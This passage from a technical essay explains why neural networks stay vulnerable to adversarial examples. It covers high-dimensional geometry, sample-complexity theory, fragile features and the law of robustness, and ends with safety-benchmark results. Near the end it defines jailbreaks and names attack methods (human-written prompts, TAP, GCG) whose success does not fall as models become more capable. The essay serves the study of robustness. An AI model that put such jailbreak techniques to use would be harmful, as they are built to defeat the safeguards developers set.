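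Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tested images even further from natural photographs. They adjusted random noise until a network was at least 90 percent confident that it showed, for example, a cat. With an ordinary network, the result can still look like noise to a person. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones confidently placed a narrower range of images in each category. But even the most robust networks included far more images than people would, and the images generated using them began to resemble the right object only for the few categories with the narrowest range.

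## Why errors stay close when average error falls

A model's error rate on noisy images can fall ten-thousandfold while the distance to the nearest input that fools it only about doubles. This follows from high-dimensional geometry if the boundary between the inputs the model gets right and those it gets wrong is roughly flat. Average error here means error under random noise, so the argument explains much of the gap between random and adversarial noise but much less of what happens under natural distribution shift.

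### From noisy copies to the nearest error

We can make noisy copies of a correctly classified photograph by adding an independent random number to each of its n colour values, drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The squares of these numbers average σ², so the squared length of the whole perturbation averages nσ², and its typical ℓ2 length is about σ√n. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528. With σ = 0.1, on a colour scale from 0 to 1, the typical length is 0.1 × 388 = 38.8.

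Suppose the model misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies, and that its errors fill a half-space, which is everything on the far side of a flat boundary. Let d be the shortest distance from the photograph to that boundary. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry a copy across it. That part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions the image has. Therefore:

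μ = probability that this number exceeds d = Φ(−d/σ)

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For μ = 1 percent, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away. Other error rates give:

| Noisy copies misclassified | Distance to nearest error | Typical noise length divided by this distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 303 |
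| 1% | 0.23 | 167 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 126 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 82 |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.79 | 49 |

Cutting the error rate from 1 percent to one in a million, a factor of ten thousand, only about doubles the distance. The tail of a normal distribution thins out so quickly that a small increase in distance removes almost all the remaining errors. Doubling the distance again would require an error rate below one in 10²⁰.

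Random noise gets longer as the number of dimensions grows, but the formula for d does not include that number. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) compares the same 1 percent error rate in images of different sizes. With three values per image, typical noise has a length of 0.17, shorter than the distance to the nearest error. With the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it has a length of 5.54, more than 20 times that distance.

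These distances are tiny compared with what most attacks allow. An ℓ2 perturbation of 0.23, spread evenly over the large photograph, changes each colour value by about 0.15 of a 1/255 step. The common ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows an ℓ2 length of up to 6.1. If every colour value had equal weight, the nearest error would lie outside that budget only if the model misclassified fewer than one in 10⁸⁰⁰ noisy copies. No measurable fall in average error would therefore raise accuracy at 4/255 above zero.

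The formula also shows how the two kinds of robustness can improve together. If a better model tolerates twice as much noise before its error rate reaches 1 percent, both σ and the distance to the nearest error double. Their ratio stays the same, much like the nearly constant gap between random and adversarial noise across Whisper's sizes.

### Other shapes of error region

A network's errors need not form a half-space, and another shape might seem able to keep the same share of errors further away. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits how far this can work. It is related to an older result about fences: among all fields of a given area, a circular one needs the least fence. For Gaussian noise, the half-space takes the place of the circle. If we extend an error region by a distance ε in every direction, the extension takes in the fewest additional noisy copies when the region is a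 half-space. For a region of any shape:

share of noisy copies within ε of an error ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ )

When μ is 1 percent and σ is 0.1, the right-hand side reaches 50 percent at ε = 0.23 and 99 percent at ε = 0.47. So even if a model classifies 99 percent of the noisy copies correctly, 99 percent of the copies are within a distance of 0.47 from an input it misclassifies. This holds for every architecture, size and training method.

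However, the inequality applies to distances from the noisy copies, while the half-space formula gives the distance from the clean photograph. These distances can differ when the errors form another shape. Suppose the errors form two half-spaces on opposite sides of the photograph, each containing 0.5 percent of the noisy copies. The nearest error to the photograph is then 0.26 away, slightly further than with one half-space, but the median noisy copy is only 0.19 from an error.

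A more extreme case is a model that makes errors only on images more than 38.96 from the photograph, in any direction. About 1 percent of the noisy copies lie that far out. The median noisy copy is about 0.16 from an error, but no small perturbation of the photograph itself could fool the model. Errors close to clean images are therefore not mathematically inevitable. Whether a model has them depends on the shape of its error regions, which has to be measured.

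### How well real networks fit

The basic relation is older than the work on noise error rates. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved for linear classifiers that the gap between random and adversarial noise grows in proportion to √n. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extended this result to boundaries with small curvature in *Robustness of classifiers*.

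One test of the theory limited the attacker to a random selection of directions. If the attacker can use m of the n dimensions and the decision boundary is flat, the smallest perturbation that fools the network should be √(n/m) times as long as it would be without the restriction. An attacker with 1 percent of the dimensions would need a perturbation ten times as long, which might still be hard to see. The measured lengths averaged within 4 percent of the prediction for two ImageNet networks, and were within 10 percent for a small network on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10.

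Ford and colleagues tested the noise formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1 percent of noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. For networks trained normally or on noisy images, most points lay close to d = 2.33σ, the line expected if the errors filled a half-space. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed furthest from this line, and its errors were further away than the formula predicts from its noise tolerance.

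The agreement is looser for individual images than for the plotted points, each of which is the median of 50 images. In one example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1 percent of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But an attack that could aim for any wrong label found an error at 0.024. That distance fits the formula only if the network misclassified about 38 percent of the noisy copies, counting all wrong labels.

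Ford and colleagues also compared networks with the isoperimetric limit. They generated 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and attacked every copy. In all five networks, the median distance to an error was close to the maximum the error rate allows. Adversarial training increased this distance on CIFAR-10, mainly because it lowered the error rate in noise.

Researchers can easily check for gradient masking by measuring accuracy in noise, since a defence that really moves errors further away should usually improve that accuracy too. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that later attacks had broken, including image compression and reduced colour depth, and found that none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

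The check can also fail in the other direction. One adversarially trained network for handwritten digits resists small ℓ∞ perturbations, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise was 78.2 percent, against 96.9 percent for an ordinary network. It appears to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which makes its decision boundary far from flat. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the earlier comparison with people also did worse than an ordinary one under random noise, but that noise was so strong that both networks got most images wrong, and the half-space formula is most useful when errors in noise are rare.

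Random testing rarely finds the nearby errors. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) could fool a ResNet-50 with a small perturbation on 94.2 percent of ImageNet images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these images, up to ten times as long as the adversarial one. For 97.5 percent of the images, none of them changed the network's answer. If the boundary were perfectly flat, random perturbations would practically never change the answer, so for the other 2.5 percent, either the boundary curves or the attack missed a much closer error.

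Ford and colleagues found that training on noise moderately improved adversarial robustness, while Sutton and colleagues found no significant gain and a large loss of accuracy. Sutton and colleagues used small networks that each separated two CIFAR-10 categories. Even when training on noise helps, many errors remain. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with σ = 0.1 and tested it at the same level. For about 40 percent of test images, it misclassified at least one noisy copy in a thousand. By the half-space formula, each of those images has an error within a distance of 0.31.

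### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Nobody knows the exact distribution of photographs or the exact shape of the set of photographs a network misclassifies. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018; also known as "Adversarial Spheres") avoids this problem with an artificial task. Each input is a random point on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network has to tell which sphere the point came from.

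A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, made no errors on 20 million random test points. Yet an attack that moved only along the inner sphere, and so stayed within the data distribution, found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

An isoperimetric inequality for spheres explains how both results can be true. If a network misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to an error is at most about −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√n. This is the half-space formula again, because each coordinate of a random point on the sphere has a standard deviation of 1/√n. At one error in ten million, the average distance is at most about 0.23.

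Gilmer and colleagues then trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data. The designs ranged from a simple network that squares its inputs to an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters. All 60 networks came close to the limit, and the relation between error rate and distance was similar for all three designs. On this task, a larger network could move its errors further away only by making fewer of them.

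The simple network is nearly perfect on average but still has errors close by. In suitable coordinates, it multiplies each squared coordinate by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and checks whether the total exceeds 1. It makes no errors if all 500 coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1. After the network was trained on a million points, 325 coefficients were outside this range, but Gilmer and colleagues estimate its error rate at about one in 10²⁰. A random point has a small value on every axis, so the effects of the wrong coefficients average out. An attacker can cause an error by moving the point towards the axes where the coefficients are wrong.

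Ordinary training does not correct this, because it is designed to lower the average loss. When Gilmer and colleagues started the simple network with all its coefficients correct, further training lowered its average loss on test data but raised its worst-case loss. After 1,000 steps, they could find adversarial examples again.

### Whether images force models to be vulnerable

Natural images are not spread evenly over a sphere, so the sphere result might not apply to them. The result depends on concentration of measure, which means that any region containing even a small share of the data lies close to almost all of it. If images had this property, every imperfect classifier would be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, however it was trained.

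In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested how much of adversarial vulnerability concentration can explain. They searched for a region that contains a given share of the images but lies within the perturbation budget ε of as few others as possible. A classifier that made errors only in that region would be as robust as concentration allows. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, they found a region that contained 14.2 percent of the images and lay within the budget of only 29.2 percent. An adversarially trained network's error rate was 12.7 percent on ordinary images and 53.0 percent under attack, so concentration could not account for most of its vulnerability.

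Two years later, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found much better regions by placing flat boundaries across directions in which images vary widely. One region contained 5.2 percent of CIFAR-10 images, and 6.3 percent were inside it or within 8/255 of it. The best adversarially trained network described earlier still misclassifies about 26 percent of images under perturbations of up to 8/255.

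The direction of the boundary matters because images vary much more in some directions than in others. If a boundary cuts across a direction of wide variation, most images lie far from it. Gilmer and colleagues found the same pattern in handwritten digits, where a half-space containing 1 percent of the digits can be an average distance of 6.59 from them, whereas the nearest error of an ordinary network with a 0.7 percent error rate was only 1.3 away on average.

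These measurements rule out concentration as the main reason that image classifiers are vulnerable, but they do not show how to build a robust classifier. Both studies constructed the error region directly and assumed correct answers everywhere else, and both acknowledge that a learning algorithm might not be able to find such a classifier. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) notes that the proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable no longer apply if each class occupies a small enough part of the input space. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the sphere result probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

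The objection does not affect the noise argument, which assumes nothing about how images are distributed. The Gaussian distribution in the argument describes the noise that researchers add, which is Gaussian by design. The argument does require that the trained model make some errors in noise and have a fairly flat boundary near the image. Networks could in principle lack these properties, but the ones researchers have tested usually have them.

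### People as a counterexample

People still recognise photographs after perturbations of 4/255 that fool ordinary networks, so robustness to perturbations of this size seems possible. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that if any robust classifier exists, at least one class of images must be concentrated in a small part of the input space. If people are such a classifier, natural images are concentrated in this way, and the proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable do not apply to them.

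The isoperimetric inequality applies to any fixed rule that assigns labels to images, including a person's. Suppose a person misclassifies 1 percent of the copies of a photograph with very strong noise (σ = 0.6). Then half of all the noisy copies must lie within an ℓ2 distance of 1.4 of an image that the person gets wrong, which is equivalent to changing each colour value by less than 1/255. This describes an idealised observer, because a person's answers vary from one viewing to the next. But it shows that people can be a counterexample only for clean photographs.

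For clean photographs, human errors do not seem to fit the half-space formula. If they formed a half-space, a 1 percent error rate at σ = 0.6 would put an error within 1.4 of the photograph. Yet people appear to tolerate perturbations of 4/255, which can be more than four times that long. Around a clean photograph, the human error region may therefore resemble the distant shell described above more than a half-space.

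The evidence for this is indirect, since nobody can compute gradients for human vision or search it as thoroughly as a network. The perturbations that changed most people's answers in the earlier experiment were about five times the 4/255 limit, but there may be smaller ones that no one has found. Still, in the 2021 laboratory tests, the best models matched or beat people on most kinds of distortion, including several kinds of noise. If such a model and a person make equally few errors in noise but only the model is easy to fool on clean photographs, error rates cannot explain the difference, which must lie in where their errors are.

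### What the geometry explains about scale

The half-space formula explains, without assuming any special flaw, why larger models can become much more reliable in random noise and still fail under a small attack. It also predicts that a model's resistance to attack grows in proportion to its tolerance of noise. This prediction fits the comparison across Whisper sizes better than the comparisons across training data, where wav2vec 2.0 improved in white noise but not under attack. Changing the training data must therefore be able to affect where errors occur as well as how many there are.

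*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) makes a similar separation in theory, proving that a classifier's excess error under attack, compared with the best possible classifier, is roughly its ordinary excess error plus a term for how exposed its decision boundary is to perturbations. Under some kinds of attack, a method that reduces ordinary excess error at the fastest possible rate cannot do the same for excess error under attack. Whether the boundary term explains the sensitivity of neural networks is still an open question.

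The formula does not cover natural distribution shift, because an unfamiliar viewpoint or a pencil drawing is not Gaussian noise around a familiar photograph. Even for synthetic corruptions, a greater distance to the nearest error does not always come with higher accuracy. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training raised average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 76.3 to 80.9 percent but lowered accuracy under the most severe loss of contrast from 85.7 to 55.3 percent. We therefore can't infer how well a model handles new photographs from the distance to its nearest error, and a gain on new photographs, such as CLIP's, does not imply that the nearest error has moved.

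## Why more data and parameters do not by themselves close the gap

High-dimensional geometry explains how errors can become rare yet stay close to ordinary images, but not why training leaves them there. Researchers have attributed these errors to the loss that training minimises, the number of examples, the patterns in those examples and the number of parameters. The explanations are compatible, since all four causes could affect the same model, but they lead to different predictions about how a larger dataset or model would affect adversarial robustness.

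### Errors that the loss barely counts

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training images, which is an estimate of the average loss over the distribution D they come from. Inputs that D almost never produces barely affect either average. Suppose the inputs near ordinary photographs that a model gets wrong have a combined probability of one in 10²⁰ under D, the estimated error rate of the simple network in the two-sphere experiment. Two billion training images would then include, on average, 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of these inputs. Ten times as many images would raise this to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the training set would still almost certainly include none.

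Adding images from new sources changes D, so errors on sketches or odd viewpoints can start to raise the average loss, and training then reduces them. But even a web collection contains almost no images computed from the gradients of the model being trained. This also fits the modest benefit of data that Zimmerli and colleagues found, because they did not search for each model's remaining errors.

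More data may not help even when a perfect solution exists. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a two-class problem that many classifiers solve with perfect accuracy, including one that is also perfectly robust. Training with any standard loss produces an accurate classifier that is easy to fool, and only adversarial training produces the robust one.

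Training does not remove these errors because a model that got the rare inputs right would have practically the same average loss. For the same reason, something other than the average loss must explain why training usually produces a vulnerable model.

We can test this explanation by changing the loss and keeping the data. Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 until it classified nearly all of its training images correctly under attack. On new images, it was about 87 percent accurate without an attack but only 47 percent accurate under one. The new loss made the network robust on its training images but much less so on new ones, which suggests that it had too few examples.

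### How many examples robustness takes

Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust learning can require many more examples than ordinary learning. In their model, every input is a noisy copy of one unknown pattern θ or of its negative:

x = yθ + σz

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, z is standard normal noise, and θ has length √d, so its d values have a typical size of 1. The noise level σ can be as high as a constant times the fourth root of d. For a photograph with 150,528 colour values, the fourth root of d is about 20. If the constant is one half, the noise in each value can be about ten times as large as the signal.

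A single example is still enough for ordinary accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label to get a weight vector w, and classifies a new input by the sign of w · x. Summed over all the values, the signal in w · x is about d, and the noise has a standard deviation of about d/4. This puts the signal four standard deviations from zero, so the error rate is far below 1 percent.

The same classifier is easy to fool because w consists mostly of the noise in that one example. An attacker who changes every value by ε in the worst direction shifts w · x by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, here about 8d. An ε of about 0.13, an eighth of the typical signal in one value, cancels the signal in w · x. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in w by a factor of √n, so resisting the attack takes on the order of ε²σ² examples, which is proportional to ε²√d.

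Schmidt and colleagues proved that this number is enough for budgets up to ε = 1/4, and that if n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, no learning algorithm does much better than guessing under attack. For a fixed ε, robust learning therefore needs on the order of √d examples where ordinary learning needs one. For the photograph, √d is 388, compared with 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. The theorems leave the constants unspecified, so these figures show how fast the requirement grows but not how many examples are needed. At ε = 1/4, ε²√d is only 24 for the photograph.

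The learner in this model only averages its examples, without any adversarial training. More data of the same kind would therefore close the gap in this model, contrary to the argument from the loss.

The size of the gap depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose values are all +1 or −1. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, and it is enough for robustness too if the classifier first rounds every value to +1 or −1, which undoes any perturbation smaller than 1. A similar rounding step greatly reduced the number of images needed to classify handwritten digits robustly, which are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

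*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves a more favourable result: in the worst case over all possible data distributions, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. This is consistent with the √d gap because the proof compares the two kinds of learning on the hardest data for each, while Schmidt and colleagues chose data on which ordinary learning is very easy. The learning method also matters. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) studies a method that combines models trained on random resamples of the data, and suggests that adversarial training alone may not guarantee robust learning.

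The gap can be much larger than √d. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) describes a problem in which each input has d − 1 large values, each randomly +1 or −1, and one tiny value. An arbitrary table assigns a label to each combination of the large values. The tiny value is positive for one label and negative for the other, so an ordinary learner can ignore the table and reach 100 percent accuracy from the tiny value alone. An attacker can set the tiny value to zero, so a robust learner has to know the table.

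With 31 values, the table has 2³⁰ entries, about 1.1 billion. A learner with 16.8 million examples has seen at most 1.6 percent of them and has to guess the rest, so its accuracy under attack is below 51 percent on average. Each additional value doubles the table, so the number of examples needed grows exponentially with d. A perfectly robust classifier always exists, but the learner cannot find it from a realistic amount of data.

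Prach and Lampert then tested how much data matters on real images. They used networks built so that the output can never change by more than the input does, which guarantees a minimum accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, each doubling of the training set raised this guaranteed accuracy by about 5 points, even though they kept computation fixed by training longer on the smaller sets. Increasing only the computation helped much less, and the benefit levelled off. But because these networks are robust by design, the results do not show that more data would help a model with ordinary training.

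Adversarial training can make a model perform worse on unperturbed inputs, and more data does not always reduce this effect either. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) compared adversarially trained and ordinary linear classifiers on data like Schmidt and colleagues'. The gap in the title is the difference between the two classifiers' losses on unperturbed test data, so it does not measure how easily a model can be fooled.

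Suppose the signal in each value has size μ and an attacker can change each value by up to ε. If ε is larger than μ, the attacker can reverse the signal, so adversarial training produces a classifier that ignores it. More data makes that classifier ignore the signal more consistently and the ordinary classifier use it more reliably, so the gap between them keeps growing. If ε is smaller than μ, the gap grows at first and eventually shrinks. When the noise is twice as large as μ, the gap grows until at least 18 training examples for an ε of 0.9μ, and until at least 36 for 0.99μ.

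*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) found that more data can even raise the adversarially trained classifier's own loss on clean inputs. The main proofs in both papers use a linear loss, and the effect may be weaker in deep networks.

### Patterns that predict the label and are easy to flip

The tiny value in Prach and Lampert's example is useful but fragile. Ilyas and colleagues argue that real images are full of such patterns and that models are vulnerable because they learn them. They call any function f that turns an image into a number a feature, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For labels of +1 and −1, they define:

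useful: E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

robustly useful: E[ min y · f(x + δ) over allowed δ ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A feature is useful but not robust if it predicts the label on ordinary images but an attacker can remove or reverse that connection. Ordinary training lowers the loss by using any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

Many weak features can add up to a classifier that is accurate but easy to fool. Suppose every colour value in a photograph is on average 0.01 higher in one class and 0.01 lower in the other, with random variation of standard deviation 1. A single value is almost useless for telling the classes apart, but a classifier that sums all 150,528 values is more than 99.99 percent accurate. An attacker who moves every value by 0.02 towards the other class reverses the pattern, and accuracy falls below 0.01 percent.

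To test whether real networks learn features like these, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then changed the label to that class. A picture of a cat might be perturbed slightly towards "dog" and labelled "dog", while still looking like a cat to a person. They then trained a new network on these seemingly mislabelled images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

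| Training images | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a class fixed by the original one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. If every cat has the label "dog", a network that learns from the visible animal will call ordinary cats dogs. The new network could only classify them correctly by learning the faint patterns in the perturbations, so these patterns must also occur in ordinary images. With random labels, visible features may contribute a little to accuracy, because the perturbation can slightly strengthen those of the new class.

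Prach and Lampert found further evidence by splitting CIFAR-10 images into directions and measuring how much the images vary along each. After they removed the 512 directions with the most variation, leaving about 2 percent of the variance, an ordinary network still reached about 85 percent accuracy. Even the 1,024 directions with the least variation, which hold 0.02 percent of the variance, allowed 39 percent accuracy (guessing gives 10 percent), but a signal that faint cannot support robust classification.

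Fragile features may not be equally useful to every kind of model. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) extracted robust and fragile features from networks trained with labels and used them to train models without labels. On CIFAR-10, a model that learned by matching altered copies of the same image kept 79 percent of its usual accuracy when trained on the robust features, but only 43 percent when trained on the fragile ones. They conclude that the fragile features are shortcuts specific to a training method. CLIP and DINOv2 learn without category labels, so they may have learned different shortcuts, but iterative attacks fool them too.

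Li and colleagues also questioned a second experiment, in which Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt CIFAR-10 to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a fairly robust network, which suggested that the vulnerability comes from the data. But Li and colleagues tested networks trained this way with AutoAttack and found little robustness. Ilyas and colleagues also note that fragile features may not be the only cause, since another researcher had constructed adversarial examples that do not use them.

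Larger datasets may teach models more fragile patterns because they make weaker correlations learnable. A pattern whose correlation with the label is ρ becomes distinguishable from chance after about 1/ρ² examples, which is 10,000 for a correlation of 0.01 and a million for 0.001. A larger model can also use more of these weak patterns. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) describes fragile features as fainter and more numerous than robust ones, so there may be many left to learn. But more data also helps a model learn robust features, which could outweigh the fragile ones.

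The evidence on CLIP is mixed. Its ResNet-50 was easier to fool than the ImageNet-trained one, which fits the idea that it learned more fragile patterns from broader data. But among CLIP's own ResNets, the larger ones took larger perturbations to fool. Both comparisons measure only how easily the models are fooled, not which patterns they use, so something other than fragile patterns may explain the differences.

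### How many parameters a smooth fit takes

A model may also be too small to fit its training data without changing its output sharply between nearby inputs. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure this sharpness with the Lipschitz constant L, the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. They proved that a model with p parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions must satisfy, up to logarithmic factors:

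L ≥ (m/σ) · √(nd/p)

Here σ² is the unpredictable part of the labels, and m is how far the average squared training error falls below σ². Fitting the data takes about n parameters, but fitting it while keeping L at a constant size takes about nd.

The proof is easiest to follow with random labels of +1 and −1. The theorem assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. For at least one of the two labels, a function with Lipschitz constant L can then match that label on at most about exp(−d/L²) of the inputs. The chance that it fits all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly eᵖ distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L².

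Bubeck and Sellke also made an estimate for ImageNet that they call highly speculative. They took 14 million images and assumed that the effective dimension is about a hundredth of the roughly 200,000 values in each image. A robust model would then need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, compared with 10⁸ to 10⁹ in the robustly trained networks of the time.

ViT-22B, with 21.7 billion parameters, is within that range, but its training set was also much larger. If the effective dimension is still about 2,000, its 4 billion pretraining images would require 8 × 10¹² parameters, about 370 times as many as it has. If developers increase parameters and data in proportion, nd/p stays the same and the bound on L does not improve.

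However, the law applies only to models that fit the noise in their training labels, so it gives no reason to expect vulnerability in models that don't. ViT-22B was trained on each image only about three times, which may be too few to fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training early could avoid the need for a large model.

Even where the law applies, size is necessary but not sufficient for a smooth fit. With about nd parameters, such a fit exists, and Bubeck and Sellke construct one by placing a smooth bump on each training example, but the law does not guarantee that training will find a smooth fit.

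Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, proved that training can fail to find a robust network at any size. For a broad class of two-layer networks in which the first layer is random and only the second is trained, sensitivity to small input changes grows at least as fast as the sixth root of the number of examples, however many parameters the network has. In a different simplified network, which approximates training both layers, sensitivity falls to the lowest level the law allows once there are about nd parameters (the number of examples times the input dimension), provided the network's nonlinear function is symmetric around zero.

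The need for d times more parameters also depends on the assumption about the inputs. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) shows that somewhat weaker concentration is enough and that the examples need not be independent. But for arbitrary data within a bounded region, Peter reports a bound proportional to √(n/p), without the factor d. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) also gives a bound that does not depend on the number of parameters and grows only as n^(1/d). For 4 billion photographs this factor is 1.00015, so it barely constrains the model. The factor of d may not hold for photographs, because the CIFAR-10 measurements described earlier found much less concentration than the proofs of inevitable adversarial examples require. However, Bubeck and Sellke's theorem also covers mixtures of concentrated groups.

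The number of parameters required also depends on how robustness is measured. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) uses the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. Peter summarises its bound as p/(n√d), so keeping that distance constant would take about √d times as many parameters as examples. For a photograph, that is 388 times as many, rather than 150,528.

A smooth fit to the training data also does not guarantee correct answers on new images under attack. Bubeck and Sellke call the link between the two an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026) resolve part of it in *Does Order Matter*, proving that a smooth model that fits noisy labels must have a higher error under attack on new data than on its training data. Prach and Lampert conclude that capacity is not the current bottleneck on CIFAR-10, because their robust networks could fit almost the whole training set with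 guaranteed robustness but did much worse on test images.

### Where the explanations disagree

The explanations predict different effects on the distance to the nearest error:

| Change | Loss | Number of examples | Fragile patterns | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More images of the same kind, ordinary training | Little effect | Distance grows | Little effect, or distance shrinks | Distance may shrink unless the model grows too |
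| More parameters, same images, ordinary training | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect, or distance shrinks | Distance can grow |
| Adversarial training, same images and model | Distance grows | Distance grows mainly on training images | Distance grows, at some cost in accuracy | Distance grows only if the model is large enough |

The results of adversarial training fit the first two explanations best. Adversarial training makes models much more robust without new images, so the loss matters. Prach and Lampert trained one architecture to either 93.2 percent ordinary accuracy or 61.7 percent guaranteed accuracy under attack by changing only the loss function. The number of examples matters as well, since adversarially trained models do much better on CIFAR-10's training images than on its test images.

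Under ordinary training, the evidence is less consistent. The small-dataset study found smaller gradients with more training images, which supports the explanation based on the number of examples. But the median perturbation grows across CLIP's ResNets, which share the same training data. This fits the capacity explanation better, although part of the growth may come from higher ordinary accuracy.

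Whether more data can help also depends on how large the attack is relative to the patterns in the images. In Schmidt and colleagues' model, the attacker can change each value by at most a quarter of the typical signal, so the signal survives and a classifier can learn it from enough examples. When the attacker can change each value by twice the signal, as in the example of the 150,528 weak features, no number of examples makes those features safe to use. Photographs probably contain patterns of both kinds. Researchers could test which kind limits today's models by training the same architecture with the ordinary loss on increasingly large samples from one source, and measuring the smallest perturbation that fools each trained model on images it classifies correctly.

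## Whether the split extends beyond perception

Most explanations for why errors lie close to ordinary inputs do not depend on those inputs being images or sounds. If training leaves rare errors in place because they barely affect the average loss, it should do the same in a language model or a Go program. This suggests that properties measured on fixed or random inputs improve with capability, while properties measured by searching for a model's failures may not. Evidence from outside perception supports the claim about searching for failures. The claim about fixed or random inputs is true of accuracy, but not of every property.

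### The premises of a general rule

The step from perception to the rule takes three premises:

1. More capable models do better on inputs that nobody chose with the tested model in mind.
2. A model can fail very rarely on such inputs and still have failures that a search would find.
3. Ordinary training leaves such failures in other kinds of system, as it does in vision and speech models.

In the two-sphere experiment, the network made no errors on 20 million random points, but a search still found points it got wrong. That already established the second premise. The other two premises need evidence from other fields.

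The first half of the rule is a stronger claim than the second. "Improve" applies to every property measured on fixed inputs, so one property that gets worse is a counterexample. "Need not" means only that capability sometimes fails to help against a search. A few clear cases are enough to establish this, even if larger models resist other searches better, but it can't be used to predict what will happen in a new case.

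### Safety benchmarks and general capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest test of the first premise. It tests whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general capability. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

They took 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have mean 0 and variance 1. They then found the weighted sum of scores along which the models differed most, known as the first principal component:

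capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ to z₁₂ are a model's rescaled scores and w₁ to w₁₂ are the weights, which are the same for every model. This single number captured 71 percent of the variation in the scores. For each safety benchmark, the researchers correlated the models' ranking on that benchmark with their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100 percent means the two orders are the same, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. They arranged every safety score so that higher means safer, and counted correlations below 40 percent as low. For vision models, they measured capability by ImageNet accuracy.

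A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model do something its developers trained it to refuse. These are the results for adversarial robustness:

| Benchmark | Contents | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Language questions that people wrote to fool older models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Language questions altered to fool older models | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Stronger alterations, computed on newer models | 45.8% |
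| ImageNet-A | Photographs that one network misclassified | 97.9% |
| Human jailbreaks | Prompts that people wrote | −31.4% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that a language model wrote and refined | −42.8% |
| GCG | Jailbreaks found with gradients | −28.4% |
| Projected gradient descent | Images perturbed by up to 8/255 | −41.8% |

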